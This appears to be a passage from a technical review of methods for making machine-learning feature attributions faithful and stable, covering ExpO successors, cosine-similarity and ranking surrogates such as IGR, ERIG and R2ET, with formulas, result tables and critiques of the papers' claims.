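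A close successor to ExpO shows the same split between the score used in training and the other scores. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that output linear weights for each input and use them to make the prediction. Accuracy alone does not make these weights meaningful. If the true rule is y = x₁ + 3x₂, then at the input (2, 4) the weights 7 and 0 give the correct answer of 14, just as 1 and 3 do. Hammer and colleagues create neighbours by moving an input part of the way towards similar training examples. They then penalise the squared gap between the network's output at each neighbour and the value that the original input's weights predict there. Because the network already outputs a linear model, the penalty does not require fitting a new one.

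On artificial data with abrupt steps, the penalty reduced the error in the size of the local effects from 3.95 to 0.13. Scores based on feature rankings were mostly within each other's margins of error with and without the penalty. One exception was the correlation with Shapley values on the same data, which rose from 0.34 to 0.81.

Akter and colleagues recommend that researchers directly measure the property they trained for and report it separately from localisation and faithfulness. By that standard, Plumb and colleagues were right to report fidelity, but, as the reviewers said, fidelity alone was not enough.

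### Fidelity and stability help with different tasks

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, separated the properties that ExpO improves together. They hand-wrote the functions to be explained and built four kinds of explanation for them: as faithful as possible, stable, sparse, and both stable and sparse. They tested these first on simulated users (small decision trees trained on ten examples) and then on 156 people who had passed a comprehension check. The people diagnosed imaginary aliens, so that they could not rely on prior knowledge.

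In one task, participants had to decide whether a forbidden feature had influenced a decision. Faithful explanations worked better than all three alternatives, since even a small influence counts and the other kinds may leave it out. Faithful explanations also did well in forward simulation, where people had to predict the output.

The third task, the closest to the one in the ExpO study, was to say whether the output would rise or fall if one feature changed. The simulated users did best with stable explanations. The function had a long-term trend with small ripples on top. A faithful explanation described the ripple at the current input, while a stable one described the trend, so the two properties conflict when the function cannot change. ExpO avoids this conflict by training the ripples out of the model. Its user study therefore does not show that an explanation of an existing model would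 help anyone reach a target by being more faithful in a very small neighbourhood.

The human results are noisy. The simulation predicted 17 differences between kinds of explanation, of which 7 held when all participants were included, and none reversed. Thirteen held among the better-performing half of each group, but that half was only about five people, since the median group size was ten. Some participants who were given stable explanations did well by ignoring them and working out the rule from the examples.

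The size of an improvement matters as well as its kind. In a preregistered study, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy curves. The class depended on a peak or a valley in one short stretch, and a heat map highlighted a region that overlapped with that stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice trials with feedback, average accuracy was 69%, 63%, 54% and 53% respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive, but Baer and colleagues could rule out a benefit of ten percentage points or more from raising overlap from 55% to 70%.

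These thresholds do not carry over to ExpO, because they are based on overlap with a known region rather than squared error. But they show that an explanation can become clearly more correct without making people much better at predicting the model. People's ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only when the heat map was fully correct, so the three and a half steps saved in the ExpO study are more convincing evidence than its participants' stated preferences.

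## Using cosine similarity to protect feature rankings

Plumb and colleagues scored stability by the squared distance between attributions, which falls whenever the attributions get smaller. A score based on the order of the features does not have this weakness, and it suits people who read an attribution as a list of the features that mattered most.

An attacker can use an imperceptible change to an image to rearrange its feature ranking while the model's prediction stays the same. Researchers who train models to resist such attacks usually report Kendall's rank correlation between the attributions before and after the change. Kendall's correlation has no useful gradient, so they train on a surrogate. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity for Attribution Protection* (Wang and Kong, 2022) proposes cosine similarity as the surrogate and supports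 the choice with a theorem and experiments.

### Kendall's rank correlation

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, compares two attributions pair by pair. Each pair of features counts as +1 if both attributions put the same feature first and −1 if they disagree, and τ is the average over all pairs:

τ(a, a′) = (2/(d(d − 1))) Σ_{i<j} sign(aᵢ − aⱼ) · sign(a′ᵢ − a′ⱼ)

Here a and a′ are the attributions and d is the number of features. The sign function is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. Identical orders give τ = 1 and reversed orders give −1. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.6 means that 80% of feature pairs are in the same order in both attributions.

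The attributions (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and (0.45, 0.22, 0.33) order two of the three feature pairs the same way but reverse the second and third features, so Kendall's τ is 1/3. Like Spearman's correlation, τ stays constant until the ranking changes, then jumps. Raising 0.22 to 0.32 leaves τ at 1/3, but raising it to 0.34 makes τ equal 1.

With more features, the jumps in τ are smaller, but the gradient between them is still exactly zero. A 28 × 28 image of a digit has 784 pixels and 306,936 pairs of pixels, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes τ by only about 0.0000065.

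Kendall's correlation also gives every pair the same weight. In the digit image, three quarters of the pairs include none of the 100 most important pixels, so τ depends largely on the order of pixels that a reader would ignore. This is a good reason to also report top-k overlap, as Wang and Kong do.

### Five substitutes

The simplest substitute is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two attributions. Chen, Wu and colleagues used it in training in 2019. In *FAR* (2020), Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues used Pearson's correlation r, with the loss 1 − (r + 1)/2, which is 0 for perfectly correlated attributions and 1 for perfectly anticorrelated ones.

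Attributional Robustness Training, or ART, which Singh, Kumari and colleagues introduced in 2020, does not compare the two attributions at all. Its triplet loss involves the image, the input gradient for the correct class and the input gradient for the most likely wrong class. If D is one minus the cosine similarity, the loss is

ln(1 + exp(D(correct gradient, image) − D(wrong gradient, image)))

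Training lowers this loss by making the correct gradient resemble the image more than the wrong gradient does. The idea is that an attribution that looks like the image should change little when the image changes slightly. Curvature penalties also leave out the comparison and instead limit how quickly the gradient can change around each input.

Wang and Kong's choice, cosine similarity, is the cosine of the angle between the two attributions:

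cos(a, a′) = Σᵢ aᵢa′ᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖a′‖)

The table compares the attribution (10, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0) with four altered copies.

| Altered copy | L1 distance | Pearson | Cosine | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2) | 0.4 | 0.999 | 0.9996 | 0 |
| (5, 0.6, 0.55, 0.5) | 6.65 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (11, 2.2, 2.1, 2.0) | 4.0 | 1 | 0.991 | 1 |
| (1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0) | 8.7 | 0.786 | 0.708 | 1 |

Only the first copy changes the order of the features, yet it has by far the smallest L1 distance. Wang and Kong make the same point with three altered images. The attributions for these images are all at an L1 distance of 0.7 from the original, but their Kendall correlations with it are very different.

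Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of ranking agreement for the first copy. The first feature contributes 100 of the 103.65 in each attribution's squared length, so the order of the other three features hardly affects the angle. The two attributions agree on the order of the three pairs that include the first feature and disagree on the other three pairs, so τ is 0. Cosine similarity would still suit a reader who only wants to know the most important feature, because both attributions rank the same feature first.

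Pearson's correlation is the cosine similarity of the two attributions after subtracting each one's mean. Adding the same amount to every feature's score therefore doesn't change the correlation, as in the third copy. This shift doesn't change Kendall's correlation either, but it can change cosine similarity.

Wang and Kong object that Pearson's correlation is unstable when the attributions are nearly equal. For example, it is −1 for (1.01, 1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00, 1.01), which are almost the same. But Kendall's correlation, the target, is also −1, while the cosine is 0.9999, so Pearson's correlation matches the target here and the cosine does not. The objection is stronger when applied to training, because a loss that swings between its extremes after a tiny change gives erratic gradients. Wang and Kong also compared a fixed vector of 10,000 numbers with 1,000 random ones and found that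 Kendall's correlation tracked the cosine more closely than it tracked Pearson's.

Smoothing Kendall's formula itself is more direct. *DiffKendall* (2023), a paper on learning to classify images from a few examples, replaces each sign(u) with tanh(Tu), which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. It proves that the result approaches τ as T grows. For the first copy in the table, this smoothed correlation is 0.49 at T = 1, 0.15 at T = 10 and almost exactly 0 at T = 100, so it can detect the reordering that cosine similarity misses.

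The idea is older than Wang and Kong's paper. *Better Text Understanding Through Image-To-Text Transfer* (2017) tried a similar formula alongside Pearson's correlation. *DT²* (2026) uses another version to train simulators to rank decision policies correctly. None of these papers applies the formula to attributions, and Wang and Kong's experiments do not include it. The computation required may be one reason, because a 224 × 224 photograph has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, although training could use a random sample of them.

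### The theorem linking cosine and Kendall

Wang and Kong's theorem concerns an original attribution Y, whose entries are random positive numbers, and two altered attributions X and X′ with no negative entries. It assumes that a series of steps leads from X to X′. Each step either swaps two entries or multiplies one entry by a number between 0 and 1, and no step increases the cosine similarity with Y. Then

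E[τ(X, Y)] ≥ E[τ(X′, Y)]

The average is over all Y that meet the condition on the cosine. The altered attribution with the higher cosine similarity has, on average, a Kendall correlation at least as high as the other's.

The proof treats the two kinds of step separately. If swapping two entries of X lowers the cosine, they must have been in the same order in X and Y, so the swap makes a pair that agreed disagree. Checking the other pairs shows that the swap cannot create more agreeing pairs than it removes. The result therefore holds for every swap.

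Shrinking an entry, by contrast, can correct the order while lowering the cosine. Let Y be (1.0, 1.1) and X be (1.2, 1.1), which has a cosine of 0.996 with Y but the wrong order. Halving the first entry of X gives (0.6, 1.1), which has the right order. Kendall's correlation rises from −1 to 1, but the cosine falls to 0.972. The theorem covers such steps only on average, so it allows this to happen for a model's explanation of a particular image.

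The assumptions also fit real attributions loosely:

- Attributions can be negative, so Wang and Kong take absolute values. The ranking then shows how much each feature mattered but not in which direction.
- The proof for shrinking steps needs any feature to be as likely as any other to rank higher. In images of digits, the pixels at the border are nearly always black, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives them zero.
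- A suitable series of steps may not exist. In simulations with up to ten features, Wang and Kong found one at least 80% of the time. They expect more possible series in higher dimensions, but searching for one there takes too much computation.

The theorem also gives no minimum increase in Kendall's correlation. It makes cosine similarity a reasonable choice, but only experiments can show whether training on it protects rankings.

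### The IGR loss

Wang and Kong's regulariser, IGR (integrated gradients regulariser), adds the cosine term to an adversarial training loss:

E[ L(x̃, y) + λ(1 − cos(IG(x), IG(x̃))) ]

Here x is the original image, x̃ the altered one, y the correct label, and IG the Integrated Gradients attribution with a black baseline image. L is the loss of an existing adversarial training method, and λ sets the strength of the regulariser.

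L keeps the prediction correct. The cosine term does not help with this because it ignores the Euclidean length of the attribution vector. If none of the attributions is negative, their sum, which is the class score minus the baseline's score, is at least as large as that length, so a long vector guarantees a high score for the class.

Ideally, x̃ would be the nearby image that changes the attribution most. To save time, Wang and Kong reuse the image that the adversarial training method has already found by attacking the prediction. This also avoids differentiating the attribution with respect to the input, which is difficult in ReLU networks. But the model is then tested against a different kind of attack from the one it trained on.

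Wang and Kong also explain how IGR might work inside a network. The gradient of a ReLU network depends on which neurons are active, so an image and its altered copy have similar gradients if they activate the same neurons. For a one-layer network with random weights and images with little variation between pixels, they show that the cosine is approximately

P(neuron active for both) / √(P(active for x) · P(active for x̃))

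If each of two images activates half of the neurons and 45% of all neurons are active for both, this ratio is 0.9. IGR raised the ratio for every dataset and training method tested.

### Rankings under attack

To test the trained models, Wang and Kong used a 200-step attack that reduces top-k overlap without changing the predicted class. They set k to 100 for the two datasets of 28 × 28 images and to 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Two random rankings of the 784 pixels in a 28 × 28 image would share about 13% of their top 100.

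They added IGR to plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART. TRADES penalises the difference between the model's outputs for the original and altered images, and MART gives this penalty more weight when the model is less confident in the correct class. Each cell in the table gives top-k overlap, then Kendall's correlation, both rounded.

| Training method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
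| Ordinary training | 32.2%, 0.096 | 42.8%, 0.188 | 46.7%, 0.166 |
| L1 distance (stronger of two versions) | 41.5%, 0.224 | 57.3%, 0.410 | 78.7%, 0.690 |
| Pearson | 51.7%, 0.379 | 73.6%, 0.581 | 72.1%, 0.548 |
| Triplet loss | 30.4%, 0.144 | 31.7%, 0.208 | 70.4%, 0.688 |
| Curvature penalty | 38.8%, 0.165 | 60.4%, 0.432 | 71.2%, 0.550 |
| Plain adversarial training | 34.4%, 0.185 | 32.0%, 0.152 | 72.2%, 0.558 |
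| Plain adversarial training + IGR | 33.4%, 0.158 | 53.4%, 0.375 | 73.4%, 0.578 |
| TRADES | 36.4%, 0.213 | 57.0%, 0.258 | 78.3%, 0.690 |
| TRADES + Pearson | 52.0%, 0.432 | 79.2%, 0.579 | 71.3%, 0.524 |
| TRADES + IGR | 56.1%, 0.454 | 80.6%, 0.657 | 80.3%, 0.694 |
| MART | 32.5%, 0.126 | 58.6%, 0.426 | 76.1%, 0.619 |
| MART + IGR | 37.3%, 0.185 | 58.0%, 0.432 | 76.6%, 0.633 |

TRADES with IGR had the best scores in every column, and on MNIST it raised top-k overlap from 36.37% to 56.13%. The benefit almost disappeared on CIFAR-10, where Kendall's correlation rose only from 0.6903 to 0.6940, so the attributions agreed on about 0.2% more of the feature pairs. A gain this small could be due to chance, because the results include no measure of variation between training runs.

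IGR improved both scores in only seven of the nine comparisons, although Wang and Kong write that it improved both over all three methods. With MART on Fashion-MNIST, top-k overlap fell slightly. With plain adversarial training on MNIST, top-k overlap fell from 34.35% to 33.40% and Kendall's correlation from 0.1846 to 0.1582, but the share of neurons active for both images, by the ratio above, rose from 0.40 to 0.43. This suggests that the cosine may have improved a little while the ranking got worse, but the published scores do not include the cosine.

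The fairest comparison of surrogates is between the two that Wang and Kong added to TRADES, Pearson's correlation and cosine similarity (used in IGR). Pearson's correlation produced about nine tenths of IGR's gain in Kendall's correlation on MNIST and eight tenths on Fashion-MNIST. But on CIFAR-10 it lowered Kendall's correlation from 0.69 to 0.52, while IGR left it about the same. The L1 method came within 0.004 of TRADES with IGR on CIFAR-10 despite L1's theoretical faults, but the two methods differ in more than their surrogates. Cosine similarity therefore looks like the safest of these choices, although its advantage depends heavily on the dataset.

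Most of the gains in stability did not reduce accuracy. Accuracy on unaltered images rose in seven of the nine comparisons and stayed the same in one. Plain adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST made attributions much more stable but lowered accuracy from 89.75% to 80.98%. Wang and Kong did not test whether any of the protected attributions were more faithful.

A model's feature rankings can also become more stable when its training loss contains no attributions. Tang and colleagues constrain only the model's predictions. They move each training image a short way along its explanation, then at right angles to it, and train the model to give the same output before and after the second step. If only movement along the explanation changes the output, the gradient has to keep pointing in that direction. Like cosine similarity, their definition of stability ignores changes in the attribution's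 overall size.

They compared this method with Softplus networks trained normally, using two datasets, two kinds of attack and three attack strengths. Spearman's correlation was higher with this method in all 12 comparisons, and top-k overlap was higher in 11. On Fashion-MNIST, under the strongest attack designed to hide the most important pixels, Spearman's correlation was 0.69 with this method and 0.54 with normal training, while overlap was 70% and 48%. These figures are not comparable with Wang and Kong's because the networks and attacks differ.

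### Newer methods that measure direction or distance

Two methods from 2026 make attributions more stable without a surrogate for ranking. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) raise the learning rate to just below the level at which training breaks down, and leave the training loss unchanged. Training with such large steps cannot settle in a narrow minimum, so it ends where the loss is flatter with respect to the weights. They prove that this also reduces the model's curvature with respect to its input, on average and under assumptions that include that training is near convergence.

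To score a model, they search for the small input change that rotates the attribution most. They scale both attributions to length 1 and measure the distance between them, minus a very small penalty for changing the model's outputs. If α is the angle between the attributions, the distance is

2 sin(α/2) = √(2(1 − cos α))

The score therefore contains the same information as cosine similarity, and lower is better. For input gradients of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNette, raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced the score from 0.61 (an angle of about 35 degrees) to 0.10 (about 6 degrees) and increased accuracy from 77% to 83%. Training with an explicit penalty on the input gradients gave about the same score and accuracy but took roughly four times as long.

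The gain was less reliable for other explainers. For Integrated Gradients, the score improved from 0.10 to 0.05 on ImageNette but worsened from 0.11 to 0.14 in a smaller network on CIFAR-10. Mehrpanah and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, an image model whose attention weights set how much information each image patch takes from the others. Explanations built from those weights often became less stable at high learning rates. The score for one of them, attention rollout, worsened from 0.12 to 0.35.

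Mehrpanah and colleagues report no rank correlation or top-k overlap, and a low score guarantees neither. The pair (10, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0) and (10, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2) would score 0.028, well below their ResNet-50's 0.10, even though its Kendall correlation is 0. A model that doesn't work can also get a low score. When they replaced ReLU with a very smooth Softplus after training, the score fell to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

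Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, change the explainer and leave the model alone. Their method, ERIG, follows the same path from baseline to input as Integrated Gradients. At each step it divides the change in the model's output among the features, giving feature i the share

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/c) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/c)

where gᵢ is the gradient for feature i. A larger c makes the shares more equal, so a sudden spike in one gradient has less effect. They prove that the part of the instability that comes from changes in the shares has an upper limit proportional to 1/c. The rest comes from changes in the model's output along the path, which a faithful explanation should reflect.

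Myana and colleagues measured stability mainly by the Euclidean distance between attributions. For a ResNet-101, the largest distance over 50 random changes to the input was 0.69 for Integrated Gradients and 0.000086 for ERIG, about 8,000 times smaller. When they divided the distance by the size of the attribution, and the input change by the size of the input, the scores were 30.3 and 1.07, which differ by a factor of only 28. Most of the 8,000-fold improvement therefore seems to come from ERIG's attributions being smaller. They also ran an attack that searches for the lowest cosine similarity, but again reported the results as distances.

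None of this shows that ERIG's rankings are more stable. At any point on the path, the shares rank the features exactly as the squared gradients do, whatever the value of c. A small input change that reorders the squared gradients there also reorders the shares, however close together the shares are. A larger c can affect the final ranking only through how the steps add up.

Myana and colleagues report three removal-based scores that depend only on the ranking within each explanation. On these scores, ERIG beat the best competing explainer by an average of 0.44% on ImageNet and trailed it by 0.40% on a dataset of pet photographs. The scores test whether a ranking picks out pixels that matter to the model, not whether the ranking stays the same when the image changes slightly.

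## Keeping the most important features in place

Kendall's correlation and cosine similarity compare whole attributions, including features that a reader would ignore. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) targeted top-k overlap instead. They wanted a model to keep the same top k features under attacks that leave the predicted class unchanged.

The distance between two attributions predicts their overlap as poorly as it predicts their Kendall's correlation. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two altered copies of an image. One copy's attribution is at a distance of 0.10 from the original's and shares 92% of its top 50 pixels. The other copy's attribution is closer, at 0.07, but shares only 36%.

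R2ET (robust ranking explanation via thickness) changes the model's training loss. The new loss widens the gap between the top k features and the rest, and it reduces the model's curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes with the input.

### From overlap to a trainable loss

The attribution φ(x) is the input gradient. Let i be one of the top k features at the original input x, let j be one of the others, and let hᵢⱼ(x) = φᵢ(x) − φⱼ(x) be the gap between them. Every such gap is positive at x, and the overlap falls only if at least one turns negative. With d features there are k(d − k) of these pairs. R2ET replaces the overlap in four steps:

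1. **The probability that a pair keeps its order.** Draw altered inputs x′ near x and measure the share of the straight line from x to x′ on which the gap is not negative: E[∫₀¹ 1[hᵢⱼ(x + t(x′ − x)) ≥ 0] dt]. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
2. **The average gap.** The bracket has no useful gradient, so drop it and average the gap itself: Θᵢⱼ = E[∫₀¹ hᵢⱼ(x + t(x′ − x)) dt].
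3. **A lower bound.** If no x′ is further than ε from x, then Θᵢⱼ ≥ hᵢⱼ(x) − (ε/2)‖Hᵢ(x) − Hⱼ(x)‖. Hᵢ is row i of the Hessian, which gives the rate at which φᵢ changes with each input feature.
4. **The loss.** Minimise prediction loss − λ₁ Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢⱼ(x) + λ₂‖H(x)‖.

Chen and colleagues use the name "ranking thickness" for both the probability and the average gap. The last two steps save computation. With ten altered inputs and ten points on each line, training on the average gap would take at least 200 backward passes per example, while the final loss adds only two. Nobody has to supply a correct ranking, because each training step is meant to preserve the top k features from the step before.

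### What an average gap leaves out

The share of pairs that keep their order can stay high even when the overlap falls to zero. In a 784-pixel image of a digit with k = 50, pairing each top-50 pixel with each pixel outside the top 50 gives 36,700 pairs. If the next 50 pixels all overtake the top 50, the overlap is zero, but only 2,500 pairs change order and 93% keep it.

Averaging the gaps loses more information. If a pair's gap is +10 at one nearby input and −1 at another, the average is 4.5 even though the order flips at the second input. If both gaps are +1, the order never flips, but the average is only 1. The average does rise whenever a gap rises, as Chen and colleagues note, but a large positive gap can offset a negative one.

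Replacing the bracket with a logistic curve would limit the credit for any single gap. At a temperature of 1, the two cases would score 0.63 and 0.73, which ranks them correctly. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (2024), considered this option but rejected it because its gradient can vanish.

Adding up the gaps over many pairs causes a similar problem. For the attribution (0.50, 0.30, 0.28, 0.10) with k = 2, the four gaps add up to 0.84. Raising the first number to 0.70 increases the total to 1.24, but the second and third features, the pair an attacker would flip, are still only 0.02 apart. The variant R2ET-mm compares the top k only with the features ranked just below them, but by default it still includes all of the top k, so it would reward the same change.

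The gap in importance between the kth feature and the next one matters in practice. In an ordinary model trained on Bank, a telemarketing dataset, the two most important features score well above the third, and the top two before and after an attack overlapped by 97.9%. On the criminal-justice dataset COMPAS, where the gap is narrow, they overlapped by 66.1%.

Training can also widen every gap by making the model's gradients steeper, which does not change the order of the features at all. A result that Chen and colleagues prove for a different purpose makes this clear. No pair can change places if the change to the input is shorter than

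min over pairs of hᵢⱼ(x) / max over x′ of ‖Hᵢ(x′) − Hⱼ(x′)‖

If the gap is 0.1 and the largest curvature difference is 0.5, the order is safe within a distance of 0.2. Doubling all the gradients doubles both numbers, to 0.2 and 1.0, so the safe distance stays the same. But for ε = 0.2 and constant curvature, the lower bound in step 3 doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, which would wrongly suggest that the explanation had become more stable.

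The prediction loss limits this somewhat, and a model that outputs a probability cannot stay steep over a long distance. Chen and colleagues do not report how large the gradients were after training, so we don't know how much steepness contributed to the wider gaps.

### The curvature term

The lower bound in step 3 is approximate, although the paper states it as an inequality. The proof assumes that each attribution changes at a constant rate along the line from x to x′ = x + δ:

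φᵢ(x + tδ) ≈ φᵢ(x) + t δ·Hᵢ(x)

Averaging over t replaces t with ½, and the worst direction for δ then gives the term (ε/2)‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖. The bound is exact if the curvature is constant. It can fail badly in a ReLU network, where the gradient jumps at kinks that do not show up in the Hessian at x. Suppose the curvature at x is zero, and the gap is 0.1 for the first half of the attacker's path and −0.5 for the second half. The average gap is then −0.2, well below the bound of 0.1. The safe distance in the previous formula avoids this error for smooth models by using the largest curvature nearby, but R2ET does not compute that maximum.

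Step 4 moves the surrogate further from the original measure by penalising the whole Hessian instead of the differences between its rows. Chen and colleagues explain that making the difference zero for every pair would force all the Hessian's entries to be equal, which they consider infeasible. The difference between two rows is at most √2 times the size of the Hessian, so keeping the Hessian small does protect the order. But the penalty also falls on harmless curvature that moves two attributions up or down together. To save time, the software estimates the Hessian's size from how much the gradient changes after one tiny step, so it can miss curvature in other directions.

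Earlier methods only reduced curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues' Hessian penalty is R2ET with λ₁ = 0. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) penalises the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which measures the sharpest curvature in any direction. Softplus and weight decay reduce curvature indirectly.

Low curvature limits how fast attributions change, but whether two features swap ranks also depends on the initial gap between their attributions. Suppose a penalty reduces the curvature difference from 0.5 to 0.25 but also shrinks the gap from 0.1 to 0.02. The safe distance, which is the gap divided by the curvature difference, falls from 0.2 to 0.08, so the explanation is easier to attack even though the penalty lowered curvature as intended.

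### Overlap under a ranking attack

Chen and colleagues tested R2ET on three tabular datasets, two image datasets and two brain network datasets, ADHD and BP. The features in the brain networks are connections between brain regions. Their ranking attack searches for a small input change that minimises the sum of the gaps. They set k to 8 for the tabular data and to 50 or 100 for the rest. The table gives the percentage of the top k features that stayed in the top k after the attack.

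| Dataset | Features | Ordinary training | Softplus | Hessian penalty only | Gap term only | Full R2ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 28 | 87.6 | 97.4 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 92.1 |
| Bank | 18 | 83.0 | 95.4 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS | 16 | 84.2 | 99.5 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| MNIST | 784 | 59.0 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| ADHD | 6,555 | 45.5 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 71.6 |
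| BP | 3,240 | 69.4 | 68.7 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 |

The gap term alone improved on ordinary training for all seven datasets. Full R2ET, which adds a Hessian penalty, did so for all but Bank. On Bank, full R2ET made the explanations less stable than ordinary training did, while the gap term alone kept all eight features in place. Full R2ET clearly beat both of its parts only on ADHD. The Hessian penalty alone did almost as well as full R2ET on MNIST and better on CIFAR-10.

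Chen and colleagues suggest that the number of features explains the uneven results. With few features, a model can easily keep the top ones well apart, and the curvature penalty hurts by shrinking the gaps between them. Lower curvature helps when there are thousands of features, because widening the gaps is then not enough to keep every pair in order. This explanation fits the results on Adult, Bank and the larger datasets. But COMPAS has the fewest features of all, and adding the curvature penalty there raised the overlap by one point.

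The COMPAS results also suggest how much the scores depend on tuning. With 16 features and k = 8, the next eight features after the top eight are all that remain, so the gap terms of R2ET and R2ET-mm are identical except for a constant factor. Yet R2ET scored 92.0% and R2ET-mm 82.1%. Chen and colleagues also tried an exponential version of each gap and reported whichever version did better, so the two losses may not have had the same form, but ten points is still a large difference between such similar methods.

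Chen and colleagues did select models fairly. For every method, they chose the sufficiently accurate model with the highest overlap on validation data, then reported its overlap on separate test data. The gains therefore carry over to new inputs, although overlap was also used to select the models.

Chen and colleagues later added an eighth dataset and significance tests. Under the ranking attack, the best of their four R2ET versions was significantly better than the best competing method on four of the eight datasets: Bank, CIFAR-10, ADHD and BP. The BP comparison excludes the Hessian penalty, which scored 75.0%, because that model predicted less accurately. The large gain on ADHD came with a drop in AUC, from 0.77 with ordinary training to 0.72 with full R2ET.

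Starting from a trained model made the method more reliable. When Chen and colleagues took ordinary models and retrained them for at most ten epochs, full R2ET reached 86.2% on Bank, above the original 83.0%. They also tried training on the ratio that determines the safe distance, which steeper gradients cannot inflate. They describe it as unstable and slow to converge, yet it beat full R2ET on all three tabular datasets:

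| Retrained with | Adult | Bank | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap term only | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| Ratio of gap to curvature | 93.1 | 100.0 | 87.1 |
| Full R2ET | 92.6 | 86.2 | 85.1 |

The plain gap matched or beat the ratio everywhere, despite the ratio's theoretical advantage. But the comparison suggests that subtracting curvature from the gap, as full R2ET does, is a poor way to combine the two when there are few features.

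### Thickness and resistance to attack

Chen and colleagues also checked whether thickness predicts how hard an explanation is to attack. For each input to an R2ET model, they counted the attack steps needed to push a feature out of the top k or, on images and brain networks, to bring the overlap below 80%. They then correlated that number with three measurements:

| Dataset | Thickness towards attacked inputs | Thickness towards randomly altered inputs | Size of the Hessian |
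|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| COMPAS | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| MNIST | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| ADHD | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| BP | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The values in the last column are close to zero or positive. They would be negative if curvature made explanations fragile, because inputs with a larger Hessian would then need fewer steps. One possible reason is that steep gradients increase both the Hessian and the gaps, so inputs with a larger Hessian often have a larger gap to close.

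The high correlations in the first column are weaker support for R2ET than they appear. The reported thickness values are all between 0.91 and 1, while the largest gradients in ordinary models are about 0.3 or less, so the values seem to be the probabilities from step 1, not the average gaps from step 2. When measured towards attacked inputs, that probability nearly restates the outcome, because it records how long each pair keeps its order on the way to a successful attack. The correlations support using the probability as a stand-in for overlap, but they do not test the loss that R2ET minimises.

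The loss failed on Bank, where the results do test it. Full R2ET was meant to raise thickness but lowered the average from 0.969 to 0.934, while the gap term alone raised it to 1.000. Chen and colleagues attribute R2ET's uneven performance to this difference between thickness and the loss they could feasibly train on. On all six datasets with published values, the model with the highest overlap also had the highest thickness or tied for it.

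### Other explainers and faithfulness

R2ET trains on input gradients, but it often makes related explainers more stable too. Compared with ordinary training, full R2ET increased the overlap for SmoothGrad on five of six datasets and for Integrated Gradients on four. On MNIST, the overlap for Integrated Gradients rose from 82.8% to 90.4%. On Adult, it fell from 71.8% to 54.0%, even though the overlap for plain gradients rose. Every other defence Chen and colleagues tested also lowered the Integrated Gradients overlap on Adult. A bank that trained its model with R2ET but showed customers Integrated Gradients could end up with less stable explanations than before.

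Full R2ET had mixed effects on the three faithfulness scores. Comprehensiveness improved on all six datasets, for example from 0.16 to 0.26 on MNIST. Sufficiency got worse on the three tabular datasets, improved on ADHD and stayed the same on the other two. The third score, the share of features one must remove to change the prediction, improved on three datasets and worsened on three.

A steeper model could produce some of this pattern without any better choice of features. If the output drops further after every removal, comprehensiveness improves and sufficiency gets worse. These scores are therefore not clear evidence that R2ET makes explanations more faithful.

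### Ranking attacks and distance attacks

A surrogate can also distort the test of a defence, because an attacker needs a differentiable objective too. Many earlier studies attacked explanations by maximising the distance between the attributions before and after the change. On ADHD, this attack left an ordinary model with 81.1% overlap, while the ranking attack left 45.5%. On COMPAS, the figures were 99.7% and 84.2%. A researcher using only the distance attack might therefore have judged the explanations fairly stable on ADHD and would have found almost nothing to fix on COMPAS.

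The choice of attack can change whether a defence appears to help or hurt. Chen and colleagues tested a fast form of adversarial training that uses a single attack step per example. On the Adult dataset, explanations from the model trained this way kept 91.4% overlap under the distance attack, compared with 87.7% for ordinary training. Under the ranking attack, the overlap was 68.4%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training.

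The ranking attack minimises the sum of the gaps, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this sum can reach its minimum without any pair changing places. If one gap is 0.5 and another is 0.02, an attacker lowers the sum more by cutting the first to 0.3 than by pushing the second to −0.01, but only the second change affects the ranking. An attack aimed at the smallest gap might find failures that this one misses.

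To analyse the worst case, Chen and colleagues describe another attack that tries to lower all the gaps at once. They prove an upper limit on the number of steps it needs, and they present this as a reason to widen the gaps because the limit rises with the range of values the gaps can take. But a higher upper limit only means that the attack could take longer. To guarantee protection, they would need to prove a lower limit on the number of steps.

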